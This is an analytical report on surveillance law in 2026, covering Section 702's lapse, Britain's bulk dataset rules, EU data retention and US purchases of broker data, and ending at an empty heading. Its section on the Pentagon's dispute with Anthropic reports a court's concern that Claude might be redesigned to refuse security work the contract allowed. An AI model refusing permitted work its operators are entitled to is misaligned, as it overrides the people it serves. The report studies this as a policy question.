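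That collapse happened mainly because President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had no known national security experience. He had also used that job to help start mortgage-fraud investigations of Trump's perceived adversaries, which ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) calls dubious. Himes said giving Pulte the power to search for Americans' data was like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, made reversing the choice a condition for further talks. The comparison with 2024 is imperfect because the 2024 bill included reforms and a Democrat was president then.

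Opposition to Pulte does not explain why 19 Republicans voted no. One of them, Thomas Massie, objected that the FBI needs no warrant to search for Americans' information. On a simple majority, the extension would have passed by 217 to 199 if all 19 had voted yes, so its defeat depended on the older privacy dispute as well as on Pulte. Bullis (2026) reported in *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* that seven Senate Republicans had already voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal.

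AI had no visible effect on the votes, although the privacy group EPIC (2026) warned in a June briefing that the government wanted to use AI on data from Section 702 and from data brokers. None of the lawmakers whom Roll Call quoted after the House vote mentioned AI, and their disputes over Pulte and warrants are enough to explain the result.

### Why the surveillance continued

Section 702 expired on 12 June, but collection did not stop. A transition clause in the 2008 law that created it keeps any existing order or directive in force until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, so the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours reform, calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027.

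Some lawmakers doubted that companies would keep cooperating. Himes said nobody had tested the arrangement in court, and Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) makes both worries look overstated. The transition clause expressly preserves the protection from lawsuits, and in 2008 the surveillance court ruled that directives issued under an earlier expired law with similar transition wording were still enforceable.

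If the certification runs out with no new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wants from an American company, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For the 2025 list that would mean about 960 applications a day, and many targets would probably not qualify. The number of legal staff could then limit collection, as well as the law. On 6 June, before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

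The push for renewal resumed after the November midterm elections, when the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Himes and Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, supported restoring it before the new Congress took office, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Pulte's brief time in charge was over by then, and the fact that senior Democrats supported the law again is further evidence that he had been their main objection.

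Supporters hoped to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026) noted in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that they had reason to hurry because the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand reforms. On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill this way. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, opposed renewal without major reforms. On 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal, and it was still pending in early December.

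### The case for renewal and the case for a warrant

Officials credit Section 702 with disrupting terrorist plots, giving insight into ransomware attacks and contributing to the 2022 killing of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri. The government has said more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That suggests the programme is very useful, though it doesn't show how much of the information could have come from other sources.

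The law's leading critics in Congress mainly want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches for an American's messages. Few want to end the collection itself. The Brennan Center lists past searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Officials say they have fixed the problem. The FBI's count of searches for Americans fell by 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and the 2024 renewal wrote stricter approval procedures into law. But the 2025 figure was 34% higher than the year before, an increase that the intelligence director's office called slight. Goitein (2026) testified to Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number could be much higher.

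The legal dispute is over whether searching stored messages is a new intrusion. CSIS's *Section 702*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax return from the tax authority. The surveillance court has agreed four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. But according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a federal judge in New York became the first to find that a warrant was required, in *Hasbajrami* in February 2025, and the case was back before an appeals court in March 2026.

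The comparison with tax returns is weak because taxpayers know that the state will read their returns. An American who emails a foreign target usually does not know that the NSA has a copy, and no judge has considered that American's case at any stage.

Officials have a better argument when they say a warrant would be too cumbersome in practice, because the FBI often searches at the start of an inquiry, before it has the evidence that a warrant requires. Supporters of a warrant say that is when an innocent person needs protection. Their case is also stronger because searches have fallen from 327 a day in 2022 to about 20 a day, which judges could handle far more easily.

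One option before Congress is to require a warrant for searches that use terms identifying an American. Such a rule could still miss much of what AI does, because a model can find people without anyone typing their names. An analyst reading a reform bill should therefore check whether its warrant rule depends on the search term or on whose messages the search returns. Just Security argues that Congress should at least make agencies demonstrate how their search and retention rules work when they use these models.

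### National security exemptions in AI laws

AI laws do little to fill this gap. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation uses them, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can be exempt too. Under the act's introductory text, a system built for national security is covered if someone also uses it for law enforcement. The act would therefore cover Hesse's police platform, but an intelligence service could run the same software without being subject to it. Governments have an incentive to describe borderline systems as national security tools, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

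The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI likewise lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect international law. Constitutions and human rights treaties continue to apply despite these exemptions, so German judges could review an intelligence service's use of AI even where the AI Act does not apply.

In the United States, the main AI-specific rules for intelligence agencies have come from the president. Joe Biden issued a memorandum and a framework of safeguards in 2024. Donald Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026, a week before Section 702 lapsed. The replacement policy requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law when they use AI but, as Just Security points out, gives no details of how they should do so.

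## Checking retention rules in Britain and Europe

In 2024, Britain's Parliament loosened the rule on how the intelligence services keep and examine bulk personal datasets. Officials openly gave machine learning as one reason for the change.

### The double lock

Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which took effect in mid-2018, requires an intelligence service to have a warrant to keep or examine a bulk personal dataset. A minister must personally decide to issue the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge independent of the government, must approve it. Both must find the warrant necessary and proportionate. British officials call this the "double lock".

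A class warrant covers every dataset of a certain kind, while a specific warrant covers one dataset. The services need a specific warrant if a dataset includes health records, a substantial proportion of sensitive personal data, or "protected data", which includes information about people's private lives. They therefore have to search each new dataset for such material before choosing a warrant.

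Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 does not limit how the intelligence services acquire data, and it does not apply to the police or to companies. MI5 therefore needs a warrant to keep a dataset that a marketing firm can analyse under ordinary data protection law.

### What slowed the services down

In February 2023 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reported that these safeguards were disproportionate for some types of data and were harming the development of new capabilities. One of its arguments was that better re-identification had made it possible in theory to link most data about human activity to real people, so Part 7 now covered datasets it once had not, even though its text was unchanged. The intelligence services wanted the safeguards loosened.

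The government asked David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords who had reviewed the bulk powers in 2016, to examine the case. In *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) found that MI5 took a median of more than three months from identifying a dataset to getting a new warrant for it. Adding a dataset to an existing class warrant was much quicker.

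The services described the double lock, which includes the judges' review, as "reasonably efficient". Most of the delay came from the work before and after it, when staff searched for protected data, built special systems to hold the files and recorded a justification for examining them. These tasks are hardest with the data used to train language models. A standard collection can contain text from billions of web pages, and nobody can check all of it for private information.

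Anderson described two uses of machine learning. Researchers at GCHQ had used bulk personal datasets to build a language model that searches documents for a term in English and a foreign language at once, so analysts can sort material in languages they do not speak. MI5 explained that its analysts could label images to train a model to detect firearms, then spend their time on the most promising pictures. GCHQ built its model under the old rule, so Part 7 had not stopped the services from training models, but they complained that it slowed training and pushed them towards using less data than they wanted.

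The warrant process also made recruitment harder. Anderson heard that bright data scientists were "baffled and frustrated" at spending months on warrants for training data that is freely available to everyone else. Unlike the intelligence services, outside companies working with them on AI could swap training sets at will.

Other complaints had little to do with AI. Intelligence officers working overseas alongside British military staff needed a warrant to move a dataset from the military's computer to their own in the same room. Some data providers lost interest when they learned of the extra rules. Anderson also gave weight to the war in Ukraine and to competition with hostile states. Machine learning was therefore one of several reasons for the change, which came when it did because the 2016 act required a review. Unlike most of the American changes, this one did not follow an attack or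 a scandal at home.

The evidence of harm is credible but hard to measure. Anderson's team had security clearance, questioned staff at all three services and confirmed many of their examples, most strikingly at MI6, the foreign intelligence service. But he published no count of missed opportunities. MI5 also hoped to halve its authorisation time by simplifying its own procedures, which suggests much of the delay did not come from the statute.

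Anderson supported a lighter regime for the least private datasets, partly because he found no international consensus for rules as strict as Part 7. The services had proposed to decide for themselves which datasets qualified, but he made his support conditional on a judicial commissioner approving that decision, since the services would always have an incentive to choose the lighter category.

### The "low or no" test

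The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created the lighter regime as Part 7A, which came into force on 14 October 2024. It covers datasets in which people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Whoever decides whether a dataset qualifies must consider all the circumstances, and five factors in particular. The government's code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (June 2025), gives an example of each factor.

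| Factor | Example of a dataset that might qualify |
|---|---|
| The nature of the data | A public telephone directory |
| Whether the people made the data public or agreed to publication | Survey answers from people who knew the results would be published |
| Whether an editor or professional controlled publication | A collection of news articles |
| How widely known the data are | Material disclosed and discussed in a court case |
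| How much others have already used the data in public | A dataset that industry or universities use widely |

A dataset can meet several of these factors and still be too private to qualify, or qualify without meeting any. Anderson gave the example of sensitive personal records that a hacker leaks to an obscure part of the dark web. Anyone who finds the records can read them, but the people in them never agreed to publication, no editor reviewed them and few people know about them.

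The factors can also conflict in more ordinary cases. If a company scraped millions of photographs without asking and researchers then used them for years, the last factor would favour lighter treatment and the second would count against it. The code adds that the country of origin can matter, because in some countries people can routinely get personal data about citizens in bulk on public forums, free or for a fee. That may describe local expectations accurately, but it also means that people whose privacy others already ignore get less protection from British intelligence.

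The code accepts that a very large dataset may contain a small amount of more private material. If an analyst comes across such material, the service must stop using that part and then either delete it or seek a Part 7 warrant for it.

### Who approves what

Part 7A has two kinds of permission. An individual authorisation lets a service keep and examine one dataset. A category authorisation approves a type of dataset in advance, so a service can authorise any dataset of that type without going to a judge.

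| | Part 7 | Part 7A |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | Minister issues the warrant, judge approves | Senior official in the service grants it, judge approves |
| A whole class or category | Minister issues the warrant, judge approves | Senior official in the service grants it, judge approves |
| A dataset within an approved category | Service adds it | Service authorises it alone |
| What the judge reviews | Necessity, proportionality and purposes | Whether the data meet the "low or no" test |
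| Urgent cases | Minister first, judge within three working days | Service first, judge within three working days |
| Search for protected data | Full | Proportionate check |
| Duration | Six months, extended to 12 by the 2024 act | 12 months |

Parliament required less outside oversight than Anderson had recommended. He wanted a minister to authorise each category and a judge to approve it, but the act lets the service authorise the category instead of the minister. The minister now approves the arrangements for storing the data and receives a yearly report. Anderson had also suggested that services notify a judicial commissioner of each dataset they add to a category. The act does not require this, though the services must keep records for inspectors.

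Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) receives a separate report on category authorisations. In a press notice, the ISC (2025) listed closer monitoring of these authorisations among the improvements its work had secured.

Anderson expected a judge to approve a single low-privacy dataset within a few days, and most datasets in an approved category to need no wait. Dropping the full search for protected data probably saves the services the most work, because they found that task hardest with large, unstructured files.

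He called the deregulation "relatively minor", partly because MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their datasets would qualify, and GCHQ about 8%. These shares describe what the services held under the old rule. A quicker route gives them a reason to collect more datasets that qualify. If a service had 100 datasets, 20 of which qualified, and acquired 20 more that did, the share would rise from a fifth to a third. The estimates also count datasets, not the people in them, so they are a poor guide to how many people the change affects.

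### Model training as a reason for lighter treatment

AI's influence is clearest in the code. At the time of his review, Anderson thought a dataset's intended use might affect how private it was, but the services had not made a detailed case for this. The act then allowed the services to define a category of datasets by its use. The code goes further and suggests that some data not normally considered low-privacy may qualify if a service uses them only to develop capabilities, such as building and testing machine learning models.

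The argument for this is that engineers training a model do not look anyone up. A service that relies on it may not use the data for anything else without a separate authorisation. But the people in the dataset have the same expectations of privacy whatever the service does with it, and a trained model can later help analysts investigate other people. The code's instructions on destroying data cover copies, extracts and summaries, but do not mention models trained on it.

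The commissioner who oversees the regime also has doubts. In the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner's office, IPCO, agrees that how a dataset is used is relevant, but does not accept that training a model necessarily points to a low expectation of privacy. Depending on the model's purpose, training "might actually suggest the contrary". IPCO raised this during discussions of the draft code, but the government kept the passage in the final version. IPCO also objected to how the services defined their first draft categories. A service that wants a category for model training will therefore have to persuade a judge that the category's limits are tight enough.

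### The critics and the limits of oversight

Liberty and Privacy International opposed any weakening of Part 7. They told Anderson that its safeguards were already minimal, and Privacy International argued that no technological change since 2016 had prevented the regime from achieving its aims. The Home Office answered that the growth in data, cloud computing and commercial analysis tools had gone beyond what was foreseen when the act was passed. Anderson agreed with Privacy International that most of the trends had been predictable in 2016, which weakens the Home Office's argument, although predictable trends can still slow an agency's work.

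The critics have a stronger case when they argue that the law regulates the wrong step. Anderson himself wrote that the law may need to focus less on how services acquire and keep bulk data and more on how they analyse it. Part 7A speeds up retention but adds no rule about which models a service may run. In November 2026, Privacy International concluded that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps on AI, and that exemptions in data protection, human rights and equality law can widen them.

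Published figures do not yet allow a proper test of either view. In 2024, judicial commissioners approved 89 class warrants and 69 specific warrants for bulk personal datasets and refused one. IPCO's table has no row for Part 7A, which was in force for only the last 11 weeks of that year. The services must record how many authorisations they grant under Part 7A, including how many did not need a judge's prior approval. The commissioner's report for 2025, published in October 2026, is the first to cover a full year of the new regime and is the place to look for these numbers.

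The totals for Part 7 may also be misleading. Warrants now last twice as long, so the services have to renew them half as often. If the annual count includes renewals, it could fall while the amount of data grows.

IPCO's capacity to check all this has shrunk. In October 2024, when Part 7A began, it cut the number of judicial commissioners from 15 to 13 and their yearly commitment from 90 days each to 80, which reduced the total by 23%, from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO expected no loss of service on authorisations. Its budget for 2025–26 was also about 4% lower, and it warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. It has also drawn up a framework to identify which uses of AI fall within its remit.

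Deletion rules also depend on a service knowing where its copies are. Martin (2026) reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that GCHQ had lost track of memory sticks, hard drives and other media, some of which may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. GCHQ described this as a failure of record-keeping and said it had fixed the problem. The watchdog report that Martin covered also found that unreliable GCHQ methods had led officers to stop five people at ports or airports on false suspicion of terrorism. Neither problem was specific to Part 7A, but a judge approving a dataset in advance would not catch errors of either kind.

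### Europol's unsorted data

Europol, the European Union's police agency, broke a retention rule and later got a new one. It mainly analyses data that national police forces send it. Its founding regulation allowed it to process data only about certain groups, such as suspects, their contacts, witnesses and victims. As forces began sending the contents of whole servers and phones, Europol could not sort everyone in the data into these groups, but it kept the data anyway.

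The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, opened an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and formally admonished it in 2020. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol to sort new data within six months of receiving them and to delete anything still unsorted. It gave Europol a year to deal with the data it already held. *The Guardian* put these at about four petabytes, or four million gigabytes, including data on at least 250,000 current or former suspects and many other people.

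A new regulation took effect on 28 June 2022, giving Europol 18 months to sort data, or up to three years in justified cases. It also largely cancelled the order to delete data that Europol already held, by letting national authorities approve their continued use. The supervisor challenged this, but the EU's General Court ruled in 2023 that the supervisor had no standing to do so.

The European Commission proposed the new regulation in December 2020, more than a year before the deletion order, so the order did not start the process. It may have added urgency, since negotiators reached a deal about four weeks later.

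Model training had a secondary role. In 2021 Europol consulted the supervisor about developing machine learning tools to analyse large datasets, and the 2022 regulation allows it to use personal data to train and test algorithms in research projects, which must run in a separate, protected environment. The main pressure came from criminal investigations, particularly after French and Dutch police broke into the encrypted phone network EncroChat in 2020 and obtained millions of messages. Europol wanted to keep those data to find criminals, and would have wanted to even if it had no plans to train models.

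### Norway, Denmark and Germany

Norway loosened its rules in a similar way to Britain. In 2022 its government proposed letting the Police Security Service store and analyse large amounts of openly available information, including data about people of no interest to it, and parliament agreed the next year. The government based its case partly on automated tools, which are of little use to a service that may keep only records it already knows to be relevant. As in Part 7A, the justification for looser rules was that the information was publicly available.

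In 2025, Denmark's government proposed allowing its domestic intelligence service to gather large datasets and analyse them with machine learning. Critics objected that the service could then build profiles of people who were not suspected of wrongdoing.

Germany's 2021 law on foreign intelligence generally limits the storage of bulk metadata to six months. The government wrote it because the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down parts of the previous law in 2020. That ruling explains the law better than any new tool does, which distinguishes it from the Norwegian and Danish proposals despite their similar dates.

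### Telecom data in the European Union

Intelligence services hold bulk personal datasets themselves, but phone and internet companies hold most telecom metadata. A 2006 EU directive made those companies keep metadata on all their customers for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014 and in later cases limited what national laws could require instead.

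| Ruling | Main effect |
|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 | Struck down the EU-wide directive |
| *Tele2 Sverige*, 2016 | Barred national laws that require general retention to fight crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2020 | Allowed general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security |
| *SpaceNet*, 2022 | Rejected a German law even though it required only four to ten weeks of retention |
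| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2024 | Allowed general retention of internet addresses to fight ordinary crime, if companies keep them strictly separate from other data |

The 2020 ruling also covered a French law that required companies to scan their customers' metadata automatically for signs of terrorism. The court held that a state may order this only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The scanning criteria must be specific and reliable, and a person must check every positive result before the authorities act on it. This is stricter than the British approach because the rule applies to the analysis itself as well as to keeping the data.

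Police forces argue that the case law leaves them with too little data, because companies in different countries keep different records for different periods. Privacy groups reply that general retention treats every customer as a potential suspect, and that police can ask companies to preserve data once an investigation begins. But these requests cannot recover records that companies have already deleted.

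The European Commission has moved towards the police view. In 2024, an expert group it had set up with the EU's governments recommended common retention rules. In its June 2025 plan for police access to data, the Commission promised to assess the impact of new EU legislation but did not yet propose any. An analyst should check what the Commission has published since then, and whether any draft covers everyone's metadata or only internet addresses.

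AI strengthens the arguments both for and against general retention. The court objected to general retention because metadata allow precise conclusions about people's private lives, including their habits, movements and relationships. Better analysis makes old records more useful to the police for the same reason, so a government that cites AI to justify longer retention also gives its opponents an argument to use in court.

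## Checking purchases and merged databases in the United States

The European debate over telecom data is about how long companies must keep it. American agencies can often buy people's location records from data brokers without a judge's approval.

### How a purchase avoids a warrant

Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, and brokers collect and resell them. The Supreme Court's warrant rule in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* covers location records that the government compels a company to hand over. Agencies hold that the rule does not cover records they buy, because a broker is free to refuse the sale. Gilmore (2025) writes that federal agencies "affirmatively assert" that they need no warrant for such data. A separate federal law stops phone and internet providers from volunteering customer records to the government, but it does not cover most app makers and brokers.

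This position is less settled than it sounds. The privacy group EPIC (2023) obtained a partly declassified report on these purchases, written by advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The advisers found that the agencies had no formal common position on *Carpenter*, and that individual agencies were reading it narrowly. The agencies also did not know how much commercial data they were buying or what they were doing with it. Their internal rules treated anything on sale as publicly available, which made it "less strictly regulated" than other information, according to the report as quoted by EPIC.

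Agencies argue that anyone else, including foreign governments, can buy the same data. The advisers warned that American intelligence would be at a "significant disadvantage" if it lost access to certain datasets, CBS News reported. Critics can answer that an advertiser with someone's location history cannot put that person on a watchlist or deport them. *Chatrie* also makes the agencies' position somewhat harder to defend. If people keep their privacy rights after switching on a location feature that Google urged them to use, it is odd to say they lost those rights by installing a weather app. But buying data still differs from obtaining it by court order, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on that difference.

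In the estimate for watching every American camera, getting the footage was a bigger obstacle than the price of AI. Brokers have already collected the data they sell, so an agency with a budget and a capable model can start analyzing it at once. Cheaper analysis should therefore have its fastest effect on the use of purchased data.

### What agencies buy

The Pentagon has acknowledged buying commercial data but has not said how much. Just Security compiled what journalists and lawmakers have found out about the military's purchases.

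| Data | Buyer | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Locations from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app | US Special Operations Command | More than 98 million downloads of the prayer app worldwide |
| Locations of smartphones, some of them in the United States | Defense Intelligence Agency | Not public |
| Records of global internet traffic, in some cases with browsing histories and the contents of messages | Several branches of the military | More than 100 billion new records a day |

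The last figure is about 190 times as many call records as the NSA received in all of 2017 under the replacement for its bulk phone programme. The comparison is rough, because opening one web page can create many traffic records, and a branch that pays for access may search only a tiny part of the database. Downloads also overstate the number of people an app tracks. Still, Congress ended the bulk phone programme even though its records contained no location or browsing data.

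Police also buy data. FBI Director Kash Patel told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information and uses it in operations, according to FedScoop.

The Intercept (2025) reviewed contract documents for an ODNI portal that would give the intelligence agencies a single place to access commercial data. The portal was a response to too many brokers selling too much data. Agencies have long had too few people to read what they collect, and they now have a similar problem with the data they can buy. They would have a reason to centralise access even without AI, since several agencies can easily pay for the same dataset.

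Officials dispute the idea that they want Americans' data for its own sake. One told The Record that there "isn't a sort of deep hunger" for it beyond what missions need, and that existing safeguards make staff reluctant to handle it. That may well be true of most analysts, but any reluctance that comes from awkward procedures could fade if an AI model carried them out.

### What the 2024 framework leaves to each agency

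The main rules for these purchases are in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). It sets general principles for all such data and adds stricter steps for "sensitive" data. A dataset is sensitive if an agency obtains it through a commercial transaction and expects it to contain either of two things:

- a "substantial volume" of information that identifies Americans
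- more than a minimal amount of data on matters such as Americans' religion, politics, health or finances, or on activities that reveal a person's pattern of life

Before buying sensitive data, an agency must check its legal authority, assess the privacy risks, try to find out where the data came from, and decide whether the value probably outweighs the risks. The agency then chooses its own safeguards.

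| Question | Common rule | Each agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dataset sensitive? | The test above | What counts as "substantial" or more than minimal |
| Who approves the purchase? | The head of the agency | Whether to delegate, and to whom |
| Which extra safeguards apply? | At least one, if the agency finds that the risk requires it | Which ones |
| How long may the agency keep the data? | It must review the question periodically | How often |
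| Who finds out? | Yearly reports to ODNI, and a public report every two years | What it must withhold to protect sources and methods |

Just Security objects that the framework does not name location tracking as a sensitive category. The objection is slightly unfair, because location records that cover a long period can establish a pattern of life, and the framework treats a dataset with more than a minimal amount of such data as sensitive. But each agency decides for itself whether the records reveal a pattern of life and how much data counts as minimal.

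Under the definitions, data count as traceable to a person if someone could identify that person by combining the data with other available information. In principle, more datasets should therefore count as sensitive as AI gets better at identifying people from their writing or movements, much as better re-identification widened the reach of Britain's Part 7. An American agency needs to persuade only its own officials that a dataset is harmless, whereas the British services had to persuade a judge.

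An agency may choose to require a senior leader's approval for "data mining", which federal law defines as searching for patterns instead of starting from a named person. This optional safeguard suits AI unusually well because an open-ended question to a language model, such as who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest, would often meet that definition if the aim was to find signs of crime or terrorism. An agency that chose a different safeguard from the list would not need the approval.

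The framework also exempts research and development. An agency may obtain sensitive data for that purpose without following the stricter steps if it notifies ODNI, has a review board oversee the work and uses the data for nothing else. Britain's code of practice takes a similar approach to training models, and the US exemption raises the same difficulty because the framework has no rule about what happens to a model after the research ends.

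President Joe Biden's administration wrote the framework, which seems to have stayed in effect after he left office. ODNI's archived list of policies carries a notice that all of them are under review, but in May 2026 the U.S. Space Force was still implementing the framework through its *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026). ODNI published its first public report on commercial data in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes the report as short but says it contains new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some spending figures. Those numbers will be a baseline for comparison with the next report.

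Sherman's main complaint is that police agencies publish nothing comparable. The framework went to the intelligence offices of the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Department of Homeland Security, but not to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which has more reason than most agencies to look up where particular people live.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a limit on the Pentagon that the law did not. The company had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, and its model Claude was the first on the Pentagon's classified networks. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

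In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the order and these dates from a later court opinion.

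The disagreement over surveillance centred on commercial data. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, Anthropic asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including locations, browsing data and financial records bought from brokers, and the Pentagon refused. This is consistent with Ezra Klein's account that officials wanted to delete a clause against analysing such data with Claude. Press accounts citing unnamed sources add that Anthropic had offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law. If so, Anthropic's objection depended on how the government had obtained the data rather than whose data it was, because material collected under Section 702 also contains Americans' messages.

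It is much less certain how far the Pentagon planned to analyse Americans' data, because its refusal to rule this out does not show that it planned to do it. The officials who explained the refusal to Axios gave another reason. One unnamed official argued that the two forbidden categories had large grey areas and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. The same official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic flatly denied this.

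On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", a label officials usually reserve for companies tied to hostile states. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

Other companies agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic's deal collapsed. OpenAI announced its deal that same weekend. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but kept control over its technical safeguards. Its first published terms limited only the "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information, and critics pointed out that this did not cover data that was for sale. In early March OpenAI announced an amendment that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on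 its classified networks for "lawful operational use" with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

### Whether the law already bars mass surveillance

The Pentagon argues that Anthropic's clause was unnecessary. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has said that the law and department policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the military may use publicly available information only for authorised national security missions, not for ordinary policing. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials and courts, unlike a software company, answer to the public for what the military does. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon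 to want full control of its capabilities within the law.

Amodei replied that such surveillance is legal only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. Just Security argues more precisely that the Pentagon's assurance depends on what counts as surveillance, and the government does not count buying data. A promise to obey the law therefore permits the analysis that Anthropic wanted to prevent. Just Security also warns that officials could use a slight foreign connection to turn military intelligence on domestic groups. The administration has already labelled some foreign political organisations terrorist and called for investigations of American groups' funding.

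The critics seem to be right on the legal question, since nobody in the dispute has identified a law that forbids the Pentagon from running an AI model on data it has lawfully bought for an authorised mission. The mission requirement rules out idle snooping, but it does not limit how many people's records an analyst may search for that mission.

Outside analysts were less sure that the principle explained the quarrel. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI policy, told Axios that it was "about personalities and politics much more than real policy disagreements". Emil Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex", and President Donald Trump had accused the company of being full of "radical leftists". OpenAI's amendment supports Horowitz's view, because the Pentagon accepted a term from OpenAI that was fairly close to the one it had refused from Anthropic.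 The nearly final contract reported in May also supports his view, because under it the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, would use an Anthropic model but not on Americans' data. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in OpenAI's terms leave the Pentagon more room than Anthropic's clause would have.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted he worried about a later fight with the Pentagon over what is legal.

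### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it, and the courts disagreed. In late August a federal judge in northern California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

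On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had good grounds to worry that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse security work that the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By then, the deadline for removing Claude had passed.

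Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the government. Full rehearings are rare, so three successes are weak evidence of the odds without knowing how many similar requests failed.

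The outcome of the litigation affects how much a supplier's terms can restrain an agency, although neither court was deciding whether the Pentagon may analyse Americans' commercial data. If the September ruling stands, a company that insists on restrictive terms risks losing both the contract and its place in other contractors' systems. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon now has eight other suppliers. The unnamed official told Axios in February that the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, so Anthropic's refusal probably left the military with somewhat worse models and some months of extra work, but it did not deny the military the capability.

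### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's AI rules for national security on 5 June, follows the same approach as the Pentagon's contracts. It imposes a general duty to respect privacy law, which adds little where that law has no rule, as with data purchases. A separate policy framework on governance and safeguards, due in September 2026, was to provide the details.

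It is unclear whether that framework has appeared. Biden's version was largely public, so a classified replacement or a long delay would be informative. If a text emerges, its treatment of commercial data will matter most. For example, requiring senior approval for pattern searches would turn one of ODNI's optional safeguards into a general duty, whereas only repeating the duty to obey the law would leave the current rules unchanged.

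### Merging federal databases

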